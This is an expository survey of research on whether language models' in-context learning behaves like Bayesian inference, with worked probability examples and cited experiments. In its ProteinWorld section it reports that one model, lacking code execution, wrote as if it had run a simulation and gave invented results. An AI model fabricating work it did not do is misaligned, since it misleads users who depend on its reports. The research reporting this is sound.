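A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Every mixture of coins produces exchangeable sequences. The converse is a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use to connect forecasts with priors. For coin tosses, it states that if a distribution over infinite sequences is exchangeable, there is a prior π over the coin's bias such that, for every n,

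p(x₁ … xₙ) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ π(θ) dθ

where h is the number of heads among the n tosses. (If the prior allows only a few biases, the integral becomes a sum.) The theorem extends beyond coins to any exchangeable sequence, under mild conditions. The items are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) once the latent variable is known. So we don't need to find a prior inside a predictor to call it Bayesian in this sense. It is enough that its forecasts, at every length, ignore order.

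De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that is infinite, or at least can be extended without limit. The gambler's program gives HT and TH the same probability, so its first two tosses are exchangeable, but no mixture of coins matches them. Under a mixture, the probability of HH is the average of θ², which can't be less than the square of the average θ. HH would therefore have a probability of at least 1/4 here, but the program gives it 1/6. The first three tosses aren't exchangeable, since the program gives HHT a probability of 1/8 and HTH 1/6. Language models have a maximum input length, so the theorem applies to them only as an idealisation.

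Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why order matters in practice. A company plans to give 100 patients either a new headache drug or ibuprofen. After 50 results, it has a language model repeatedly generate the other 50 to help decide whether to stop early. The trial's design guarantees that the order of patients carries no information. If the model's forecast for a patient depends on whether it generates that patient first or last, the company gets two answers to the same question.

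Exchangeability implies a weaker condition, the martingale property. Given the same data, the forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for any later item:

p(xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁ … xₙ) = p(xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁ … xₙ) for all n and k

To forecast a later item, the model has to generate the items in between and average over the possibilities, so the property means that generating data from its own distribution first does not change a forecast on average. With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the forecast for heads is 8/12. If the model generates one more toss, the forecast rises to 9/13 after heads, which has probability 8/12, or falls to 8/13 after tails, which has probability 4/12. The average is still 8/12 because the toss came from the model's own forecast and contains no new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call violations "introspective hallucinations", because the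 model changes its predictions by querying itself.

### A coin that tends to repeat itself

Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, and gives each later toss a probability of 0.9 of repeating the one before. It gives HHT a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 and HTH a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Any mixture of coins would give these strings the same probability, because both have two heads and a tail. The predictor also lacks the martingale property. After a head, it gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss but 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on the one after.

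A third kind of predictor has the martingale property but is not exchangeable. Its forecast starts at 0.5 and, after each toss, moves a fifth of the way towards the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails), so recent tosses count for more than old ones.

| Predictor | HHT | HTH | THH | Heads next, after one head | Heads on the toss after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
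| Repeats the last toss with probability 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Moves a fifth of the way to each result | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Failing a martingale test therefore rules out a mixture of coins, but passing one does not establish it. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *From Drift to Coherence*, exchangeability guarantees a latent variable with a proper prior and likelihood, while the martingale property guarantees only a "martingale posterior", a distribution over the forecast that the predictor would eventually reach if it kept generating data. The forecast of the predictor that moves a fifth of the way toward each outcome can settle only at 0 or 1, because any mixture of heads and tails keeps it moving. After one head, its martingale posterior gives a probability of 0.6 to ending in unbroken heads and 0.4 to ending in unbroken tails. This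 is a coherent distribution over an unobserved quantity, but that quantity is not the bias of a coin that produced the earlier tosses.

The repeating predictor is Bayesian about a different class of hypotheses, although it isn't a mixture of coins. It is a Markov source, and a Bayesian who was certain of that source would make the same forecasts. If we rewrite the record as repeats and switches, HHT becomes "repeat, switch" and HTH becomes "switch, switch". Each item is then independent, with a probability of 0.9 for a repeat, so the sequence of repeats and switches is exchangeable even though the sequence of tosses isn't.

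Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in several language models and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their argument supports the narrower conclusion that these models don't forecast like a Bayesian who assumes the items are i.i.d. given some parameter. A model trained on web text might reasonably give some weight to the possibility that the items came from another source, such as a person inventing a list of tosses and trying to make it look random. A Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would violate the martingale property too. This wouldn't justify a violation in the drug trial, because the company knows that order is irrelevant and needs a model that treats it as irrelevant.

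A test also needs a tolerance, since no trained network will satisfy an equation exactly. Falck and colleagues point out that small departures accumulate when a model generates long sequences. A model with a 1% chance at each step of abandoning the coin-tossing task has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. They therefore limit their tests to fairly short generated sequences and compare the results with the spread they would expect from a Bayesian predictor.

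### What can forecasts reveal about a prior?

A model's first forecast of a coin flip reveals only the prior average of θ, the coin's probability of heads. This forecast is 0.5 both for a prior that puts all its weight on a fair coin and for one split equally between coins with θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. After one head, the first prior still gives 0.5, but the second gives 0.68. The probability of two heads in a row reveals the average of θ², which is 0.25 under the first prior and 0.34 under the second. The probabilities of longer runs of heads reveal the averages of higher powers of θ.

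Two different priors can give the same predictions for more than one toss. A Beta(8/9, 8/9) prior, which is nearly uniform, gives every sequence of up to three tosses the same probability as the mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, though, the Beta prior gives heads a probability of 0.67 on the next toss, and the mixture gives 0.80. A researcher who tested a model only on short sequences could not tell whether its prior covered two kinds of coin or nearly every kind. Falck and colleagues note that whole generated sequences can determine the distribution over the coin's bias.

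Some parts of a prior cannot be determined, however long the sequences are. For example, if two mints both make coins with a bias of 0.8, no number of tosses can show how a predictor divides its probability between the mints.

The prior and the likelihood are also hard to separate. Suppose that after seeing some evidence, a predictor assigns probability 0.8 to a coin being the 0.8 coin rather than the 0.2 coin. It might have started at 0.5 and treated the evidence as four times more likely under the 0.8 coin, or started at 0.8 and treated the evidence as irrelevant. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so any change in one can offset a change in the other unless something else fixes one of them.

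A model's internal activity might supply more information than its forecasts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, study a model's representation of a prompt, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the next-token probabilities. They assume that unobserved concepts, such as a text's topic or sentiment, generate both the prompt and the next token. Under their conditions,

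representation of prompt x ≈ A × [log p(c | x) for every combination of concepts c] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. The representation would then carry the log posterior over concepts, apart from an unknown linear transformation. This would help to explain why researchers can often detect a concept in a network with a simple weighted sum of its activity.

The theorem's conditions are strong, though Liu and colleagues call them mild. The model's next-token probabilities must equal the true ones. The prompt and the next token must be independent once the concepts are known, so the concepts must include everything that links the two, grammar as well as topic. The text must also nearly determine the concepts, and certain changes of token must hardly affect which concepts are probable. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem on simulated data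 and on three families of language models.

Even if all the conditions hold, the matrix A may lose most of the information in the posterior. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and a representation of a few thousand numbers cannot preserve a separate probability for each. The result also describes only the posterior, so recovering the prior would require the likelihood. Because the theorem assumes that the concepts generate the text, it cannot be evidence that they do, but researchers can use it to look for a named concept inside a model.

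### Explanation "as if"

Psychologists argued over the same problem when Bayesian models of the human mind became popular. Bowers and Davis (2012) recount in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* that Jones and Love (2011) attacked a "Bayesian fundamentalism" that derives theories of behaviour from the task and the environment, with little attention to the brain. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody held this view, and that Bayesian researchers cared a great deal about algorithms, neural circuits and rival models.

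In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argued that researchers can choose priors, likelihoods and goals after seeing the data, so that almost any behaviour can come out as nearly optimal. One of their examples is an illusion in which moving objects look slower at low contrast. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it in 2002 with a prior that favours slow movement and has more influence when the view is poor. The three acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that the model could fit this result too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

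The same worry applies to Dennis Norris's model of reading. The model originally used a word's frequency as its prior, which accounts for the faster recognition of common words. People also recognise words faster if they learned them early in life, and Norris suggested that the prior could include this. Flashing a word for 50 milliseconds made the same word easier to recognise afterwards, which he and a colleague attributed to a temporary rise in its prior. Each explanation may be right, but if researchers can adjust the prior to account for any influence on reading speed, a good fit is weak evidence that readers are Bayesian.

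Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that a Bayesian model describes the problem a mind is solving and the ideal solution, rather than the mechanism. They compared it to aerodynamics, which explains why a wing must have certain properties but not how bone and muscle provide them. A person could approximate Bayesian inference by remembering past examples and relying on those most similar to the present case. The remembered examples would serve as the prior and their similarity to the present case as the likelihood, so the person would not need to store probabilities or explicitly use Bayes' rule.

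Griffiths and colleagues argued that a particular Bayesian model, with its prior and likelihood stated, can be falsified, but the Bayesian framework can't. The same is true of other frameworks, such as the germ theory of disease and the idea that thought emerges from networks of simple units. Scientists judge a framework by whether it keeps producing models that make successful new predictions. Griffiths and colleagues also pointed out that non-Bayesian models have just as many adjustable parts, which are often less visible.

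The distinction is sound, but it doesn't justify a model whose prior came from the data it explains. Bowers and Davis replied that another set of priors and likelihoods would probably fit just as well, so a good fit gives little support to the set a researcher chose. They agreed that the framework should be judged by its productivity, and said it would be an important contribution to make a new prediction that existing non-Bayesian models miss. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), whom Griffiths and colleagues cite, avoided choosing a prior after seeing the results. They tested whether people's predictions about various quantities reflected the real distributions of those quantities. They estimated the distributions from data and derived the model's predictions directly from them.

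The two sides also disagreed over whether anyone had made a claim about mechanism. Bowers and Davis define this as the claim that the mind stores priors as probability distributions, computes likelihoods from incoming data and multiplies the two for at least some alternative hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues doubted that anyone believed this, and Bowers and Davis replied with quotations that seemed to show otherwise. For language models, the claim about mechanism should be kept separate from the "as if" claim because the two need different evidence. Accurate forecasts support only the "as if" claim, since even the program that counted coin records could make them.

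*Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument about levels to artificial networks. It presents neural networks and Bayesian models as complementary, and suggests that a Bayesian approach may be especially useful for large, opaque networks trained on proprietary data. In one respect the approach has a firmer basis here than in psychology, because developers know they trained a base model to minimise log loss, whereas researchers have to guess what problem the brain evolved to solve. But if the training data are secret, outsiders cannot count how often each kind of source occurs, which would be the most direct way to fix the prior in advance. They have to estimate the prior from some of the model's outputs and test that estimate on others.

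### Name the variable, fix the prior, predict a number

A claim that a model is Bayesian is testable if it specifies the latent variable, fixes the prior before the test, and predicts a number that wasn't used to choose the prior. Feder and Urbanke's comparison of transformers with informed Bayes met this standard because they knew the sources and could calculate the errors that a mistaken prior should cause. The same approach can work without access to the training data.

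Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.60 before any tosses and 0.64 after one head, and someone claims that it is Bayesian about the coin's bias. Naming that variable is enough to make the claim testable, even without specifying a prior. By the martingale property, the forecasts after a head and after a tail, weighted by 0.60 and 0.40, must average 0.60, so the forecast after one tail must be 0.54. If the model gives 0.60 instead, the claim is false for every prior over the bias.

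Forecasts after longer runs depend on the prior. A Beta(5.4, 3.6) prior fits both initial forecasts and predicts a forecast of 0.28 after ten tails in a row. If the model instead gives 0.45, this prior is wrong. A defender could switch to a prior split equally between coins with biases of about 0.445 and 0.755, which fits all three forecasts. Bowers and Davis object to this kind of adjustment, but the new prior could also turn out to be wrong. It includes no coin with a bias below 0.445, so it predicts that the model will still give heads a probability of about 0.45 after twenty tails, or two hundred.

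## Do deployed language models update as a Bayesian would?

General-purpose language models usually shift their probabilities in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but often by the wrong amount. Their forecasts can also drift when they generate their own data, or change with the order of the examples in a prompt. Models that reason in writing before they answer do much better, at least on problems where the prompt gives the prior and the likelihoods. These results show that the models can do the calculation, but they could do it without having a stable prior of their own.

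### Forecasts from a model's own data

The martingale property requires a model's forecast to stay the same on average after the model generates more data. Falck and colleagues checked it on six models from 2023 or earlier: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the coin experiment, the prompt contained 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and each model generated many continuations of 25 or 100 tosses. They measured whether the average toss changed along the continuation, and whether the correlation between two generated tosses depended on how far apart they were. Neither should happen if the model is averaging over possible biases. They calculated the same statistics for a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior and checked whether each model's results fell within the predictor's 95% range.

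With 25 generated tosses, most models' results were consistent with Bayesian updating. GPT-4 was the main exception, for the coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 tosses, models departed from Bayesian updating more often. An unusual prior over the coin's bias can't easily explain these failures, because 50 real tosses outweigh most priors. When Falck and colleagues replaced the uniform prior with Beta(1, 11), which gives tails a 92% probability before any tosses, the limits of the range in one test moved by only about 0.0001.

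GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on the coins but worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both undergone it. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. The ranking changed with the task. When the prompt contained 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and the models generated 50 more, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-4 was not in this test. A third experiment used written patient records in which the disease had a probability of 0.7 with a certain symptom and 0.3 without it. Given 80 records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated 40 more, and both departed from the Bayesian range.

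A Bayesian also becomes more certain at a known rate as data accumulates. With four times as many tosses, the spread of its estimates of a coin's bias falls by about half. Falck and colleagues estimated this spread for language models from how they continued a record of fair coin tosses. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

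Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice quiz questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to the prompt. There were only a few possible answers, so they could read off the model's exact probabilities. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled.

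Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average forecast is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, so the later stability is only limited evidence for it. For example, the predictor that repeats the last toss with probability 0.9 lacks the property, yet its forecast for heads, averaged over many runs, is 0.5 at every step.

The distribution that a model settles on can also be worse than its first answer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took the answer from a long run of repeated answers. Starting each run with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Compared with asking directly, this method nearly doubled the calibration error on CommonsenseQA, from 0.107 to 0.197, but nearly halved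 it on a test of academic knowledge, from 0.246 to 0.128.

### The cost of a particular order

Other tests measure how a model's forecast changes in response to evidence that someone else supplies. Gupta and colleagues used tosses of biased coins, for which the exact posterior is known, and concluded that enough coin flips can make language models act Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and calculate how much worse this makes the models' forecasts.

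Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.7 after some set of tosses. A model forecasts 0.6 when it reads the tosses in one order and 0.8 when it reads them in another. The average of its forecasts is exactly right. But the first forecast has an expected log loss 0.031 bits above the Bayesian one, and the second 0.041 bits, so a user who picks an order at random loses 0.036 bits on average. Chlon and colleagues prove that the excess loss always splits up in this way:

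average excess loss of a single order = excess loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using a single order

The last term is zero only if every order gives the same forecast. A small total excess therefore limits how much the order can change the forecast.

They measured the excess for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. After 256 tosses, it was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. For sequences of four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures are small, but a program that forecast the observed frequency would also be close to the Bayesian answer after 256 observations.

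Short records are a better test. After three heads and no tails, the observed frequency gives tails a probability of zero, while any reasonable Bayesian forecast leaves it some chance. Chlon and colleagues compared both rules with the smaller Qwen model's forecasts, averaged over the possible orders of the tosses. After four tosses, the model was much closer to the Bayesian forecast (0.011 bits away) than to the observed frequency (about 0.145 bits away). They mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each forecast, which keeps the distances finite. The test couldn't reliably distinguish between two Bayesian priors, one uniform and one with more weight near 0 and 1.

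The model was further from the Bayesian answer when it had to predict numbers. Chlon and colleagues gave it pairs of numbers related by a straight line plus noise and scored its probabilities for the next digit. The excess over the Bayesian score was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 bits after 100.

In more practical tasks, averaging forecasts over different orders reduced the loss by widely varying amounts. For 1,200 multiple-choice questions, the researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt and tried 16 orders. Averaging lowered the smaller Qwen model's loss by only 0.0023, from 0.7235 to 0.7212 in natural logarithms. When the model had to answer questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 per token. The reduction for Llama-3.1-8B on the same task was about a tenth of that. Mathematically, averaging can't raise the loss above that of a typical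 single order, so only the size of these reductions is informative.

"Bayesian in expectation" therefore describes an average over many prompts, and most users send only one. The claim's reliability also depends on the quality of the reference forecast. Chlon and colleagues had exact references for coins, symbols and straight lines, but not for the multiple-choice questions or the passages. The gains on the questions and passages show how much order matters, but not how close the average is to a Bayesian answer.

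### When order is evidence

An order effect may also be a correct inference about an unusual prompt. Order matters in diaries, news feeds and proofs, so a Bayesian who had learned from them would give some weight to the possibility that the prompt came from a source of that kind.

An experiment by Chlon and colleagues gives the argument some support. They changed the numbers that encode each token's position in the smaller Qwen model, so that every example in the prompt appeared to start at the same place. On a task where order was irrelevant, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, and the loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a second task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660, so the model needed the original position numbers there. Small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained on coin tosses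 without position numbers had no order effects, but a model without that information would be of little use for reading prose.

This explains why a language model has order effects, but it doesn't make them all correct. A Bayesian could start out suspecting that order matters and stop as evidence against it accumulated, or as soon as it learned from the prompt that someone had shuffled the examples. Anyone who defends a particular order effect as inference should be able to name the kind of source the model is allowing for and predict which orders will raise the forecast.

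The defence also applies only to tests that assume exchangeability. It can't explain why a model's posterior differs from the product of its own prior and likelihood, or why its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to more than 1.

### How far evidence moves the odds

Bayes' rule makes an exact prediction about how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, c₁ and c₂. If x is the evidence, then

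log [p(c₁ | x) / p(c₂ | x)] − log [p(c₁) / p(c₂)] = log [p(x | c₁) / p(x | c₂)]

The left-hand side is the change in the log odds, and the right-hand side is the log of the likelihood ratio. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides from the token probabilities of base models. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers to read "social observers". One prompt gives the model's prior for each author. A second names the author and gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the phrase about social observers. A third begins with that phrase and gives the posterior for each author.

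The evidence comes after the author in one prompt and before the author in another. The probabilities from these prompts can disagree without violating the chain rule, so a model can fail the test. Imran and colleagues repeated the test for 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation, in ten categories. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes in log odds. They also fitted a line to the results, which would have a slope of 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

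| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

The coefficient rose with model size in nearly every comparison within a family, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. It also rose with scores on six common benchmarks, though two of these trends were not statistically significant. Larger models tend to score higher on benchmarks, so these results don't separate the effect of size from that of ability. The results also don't cover assistants, because Imran and colleagues tested only base models with fewer than 15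 billion parameters.

All the models tested changed their odds too little. With a slope of 0.457, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 2.9. If the odds start even, the probability rises to 0.74 instead of 0.91. A correlation coefficient doesn't measure this kind of error, because a model that always moved its log odds a tenth as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1.

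That difference may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier study measured the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions. Both findings could be right if larger models are better at judging which evidence is stronger but no better at judging how strong it is.

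The shortfall may also be smaller than the slopes suggest. The test uses the probability of an exact phrase as the likelihood, which only roughly measures how well the evidence fits each hypothesis. Errors in the predicted changes would flatten the fitted line even if a model updated correctly. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the models assigned the evidence a lower probability, but they did not establish why.

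*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help people understand a system that only approximates Bayesian inference, and that knowing where the system deviates is valuable. For instance, if a language model reliably moved its log odds half as far as Bayes' rule requires, a user could correct for the difference.

### When the incoherent answer is better

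An incoherent update can be more accurate than a coherent one. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to update on evidence. The reference was the product of the model's own prior and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned heuristic, which often did better on the final task than the exact Bayesian calculation.

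Suppose two newspapers report that a company is in trouble. A model starts with even odds and treats each report as four times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If it multiplies the two likelihood ratios, it gets odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. But if the second newspaper copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the correct odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. A model that moved its log odds only half as far as its own likelihoods implied would also get 0.80.

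Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in such cases, and that exact Bayesian updating preserves the mistakes. Alternatively, the likelihoods a model gives when asked may omit something it uses when judging the evidence as a whole, such as the fact that newspapers copy each other. Either way, coherence with a model's own numbers is not a good substitute for accuracy. Someone who needs to audit a decision may still prefer the coherent method, because they can follow the steps that lead to its result.

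### Dutch books

Many applications rely on probabilities that a model states in its answer, so researchers also check whether those numbers satisfy the basic rules of probability. One method is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes an agent lose money whatever happens. No such set exists if the agent's probabilities satisfy the rules. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5, when exactly one of them must occur. If it treats these as fair prices, it should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs and 0.50 for a similar ticket on B. It would then pay 1.10 for the pair and get back 1. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, someone could buy both tickets from the agent and be sure of a profit.

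Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that the probabilities models stated often broke the rules of probability, and did so in systematic ways, as people's judgments do. When the models were asked about the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for events in the middle of the probability range, as people's answers also do.

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B with questions about future events, using ten scenarios for each of three rules of probability. The rules were that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, that an event must be at least as likely as a narrower version of itself, and that two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, the violation rate was above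 50% for almost every combination of model and rule.

Some of the violations were large. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not, which add up to 123%. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass in eastern Ukraine and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it.

When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. Their result also doesn't show that the models use a coherent distribution within a conversation, because a model that has just written 0.35 has that number in its prompt and can subtract it from 1.

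The rate across conversations probably overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a violation, and sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. A model that answered 30% once and 35% the next time could fail the test even if the two questions were identical. Asking each question twice in the same words would show how many violations come from sampling alone. Some of the paired descriptions also aren't quite equivalent. Nvidia's share price can dip below $100 during a day without closing below it, and a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These objections matter most for small differences between answers, and don't account for a total of 123%.

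Coherence at one moment also doesn't guarantee correct updating. An agent's probabilities could add up to 1 both before and after it sees some evidence, yet change by the wrong amount.

### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with ProteinWorld, a set of invented scientific problems in which a model must identify an unknown protein from experiments. The prompt states a prior over the possible proteins, the distribution of each protein's hidden attributes, and how the experiments depend on those attributes. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior from this information. The researchers ran 40 trials, each with eight possible proteins and up to six experiments.

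The first test used five open-weight models without reasoning, so they had to give their probabilities immediately. Their probabilities all diverged substantially from the exact posterior after a few experiments. The models also chose which experiment to do next. A Bayesian program that made its own choices ended up giving the correct protein a probability at least 0.30 higher on average than any of the models did.

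A smaller example with four proteins shows the typical mistake of the stronger models. Each protein had a prior probability of 0.25, and one experiment returned −1.47. The likelihood of that result was 0.354 for Xylocorein, about 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. Xylocorein's posterior should have been 0.967, or odds of 29 to 1. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It picked the right protein and excluded the right two, but greatly understated the strength of the evidence. With reasoning, the same model calculated each likelihood in turn and got 0.967.

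Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, which brought all three close to the exact answer in the full trials. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model ran out of space before finishing. After finding the right answer, the models often wasted thousands of tokens checking it.

The second environment, the game of Twenty Questions, had no external answer to compare with. Filbry and colleagues instead asked the model whether each animal on a list fitted all the answers so far, and compared its responses with the product of its own probabilities for the separate answers. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

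Reasoning was not enough when the posterior had no exact formula. In the hard version of ProteinWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to simulate many random cases and average the results. It had no way to run such a simulation, but it wrote as if it had done so and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run computer code, it carried out the simulation correctly. One of their examples shows the difference:

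| Protein | Gemini's posterior with reasoning only | Gemini's posterior with reasoning and code | Reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

The evidence left all four proteins plausible, but the invented results looked like a confident discovery. When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average attributes and gave Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of exactly zero. That is a serious error in a sequence of experiments, because no later evidence could raise either probability above zero. Not every model invented a simulation. Gemma-4-31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

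### Having a prior and being able to use one

These experiments test whether a system's forecasts fit a fixed prior and whether it can apply Bayes' rule to a prior it is given. A system can have either ability without the other. The program that counted coin records makes forecasts that fit a fixed prior, but it can't act on a request to assume that 90% of coins are fair. A pocket calculator can help someone apply Bayes' rule to any prior they enter, but it has no prior of its own.

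People who say that a language model has learned a prior that each prompt updates are describing something like the counting program. The relevant evidence comes from tests in which the model has to supply the prior, such as the continuations of coin records, the shuffled examples and the base models' judgements about authors. This evidence is mixed, because the forecasts are often close to Bayesian ones in simple cases but vary with features of the prompt that should be irrelevant. ProteinWorld tests the calculator's ability, since the prompt supplies the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods. A model could succeed at it and still show all the failures found in the other tests.

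Applying Bayes' rule correctly wouldn't remove the contradictions between conversations. Gemini's two answers about Taiwan imply a 35% chance of a blockade in one conversation and 12% in the other. Suppose the model then received evidence that was four times as likely if a blockade was coming as if it wasn't, and updated perfectly in both conversations. Its posteriors would be 68% and 35%, so it would still have no single probability for a blockade.

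Further training can improve updating when nobody states the prior. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe an experiment they ran at Google Research with Linlu Qiu and other colleagues. A model acted as a travel assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. Each round offered three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. The model chose one and was then told which one the user preferred. A Bayesian program that kept a distribution over the user's preferences was right 81% of the time by the last round. The language models did considerably worse, and many stopped improving after the first round. Human participants improved more than most of the models but also fell short of the Bayesian program.

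The researchers then fine-tuned some models on the choices of an assistant that always knew what the user wanted, and others on the guesses of the Bayesian program, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Both kinds of training helped, but the Bayesian program's guesses worked better. A plausible reason is that the correct choice in the first round depends on preferences that no assistant could know yet, so a model can't learn from it how to guess under uncertainty. After this training, the models made the same choice as the Bayesian program about 80% of the time. They also got better at recommending hotels and web shop products, although they had trained only on flights.

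The transfer suggests that the models learned more than facts about flights. However, agreement on choices is a looser standard than agreement on probabilities, because many posteriors would favour the same flight. The researchers also designed the population that the simulated users came from. The trained models may have learned which preferences are common in that population as well as how to update on a user's choices, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

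Engineers can also keep the prior outside the model. In BED-LLM, a system that plays Twenty Questions, a program keeps the list of possible animals and does the probability calculations. The language model proposes animals and questions, and the only probabilities it supplies are those of a "yes" or "no" for a given animal and question. Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models played as well without this program, and better in parts of the game. They still recommend storing an explicit record of a model's probabilities, so that the model can start each conversation from the same probabilities and people can inspect them.

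## Can a model's prior be measured, and does it explain its errors?

Researchers can extract a stable distribution from a language model, but it is the model's prior only if the model updates on evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The idea of a prior has been more useful for predicting errors. Models make more mistakes when the right answer is unusual text, even in tasks such as decoding a cipher, where only the rules should matter. A Bayesian account predicts this pattern, as do others.

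### A chain of learners

A model's first forecast reveals only the average of its prior. One candidate for measuring the whole distribution is iterated learning, which began as a model of how languages change. A learner sees some data, infers a hypothesis about their source and produces new data from that hypothesis. The next learner sees only the new data and does the same. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of Bayesian learners who share a prior and a likelihood. If each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior, the distribution of hypotheses converges to the prior, whatever data the first learner saw.

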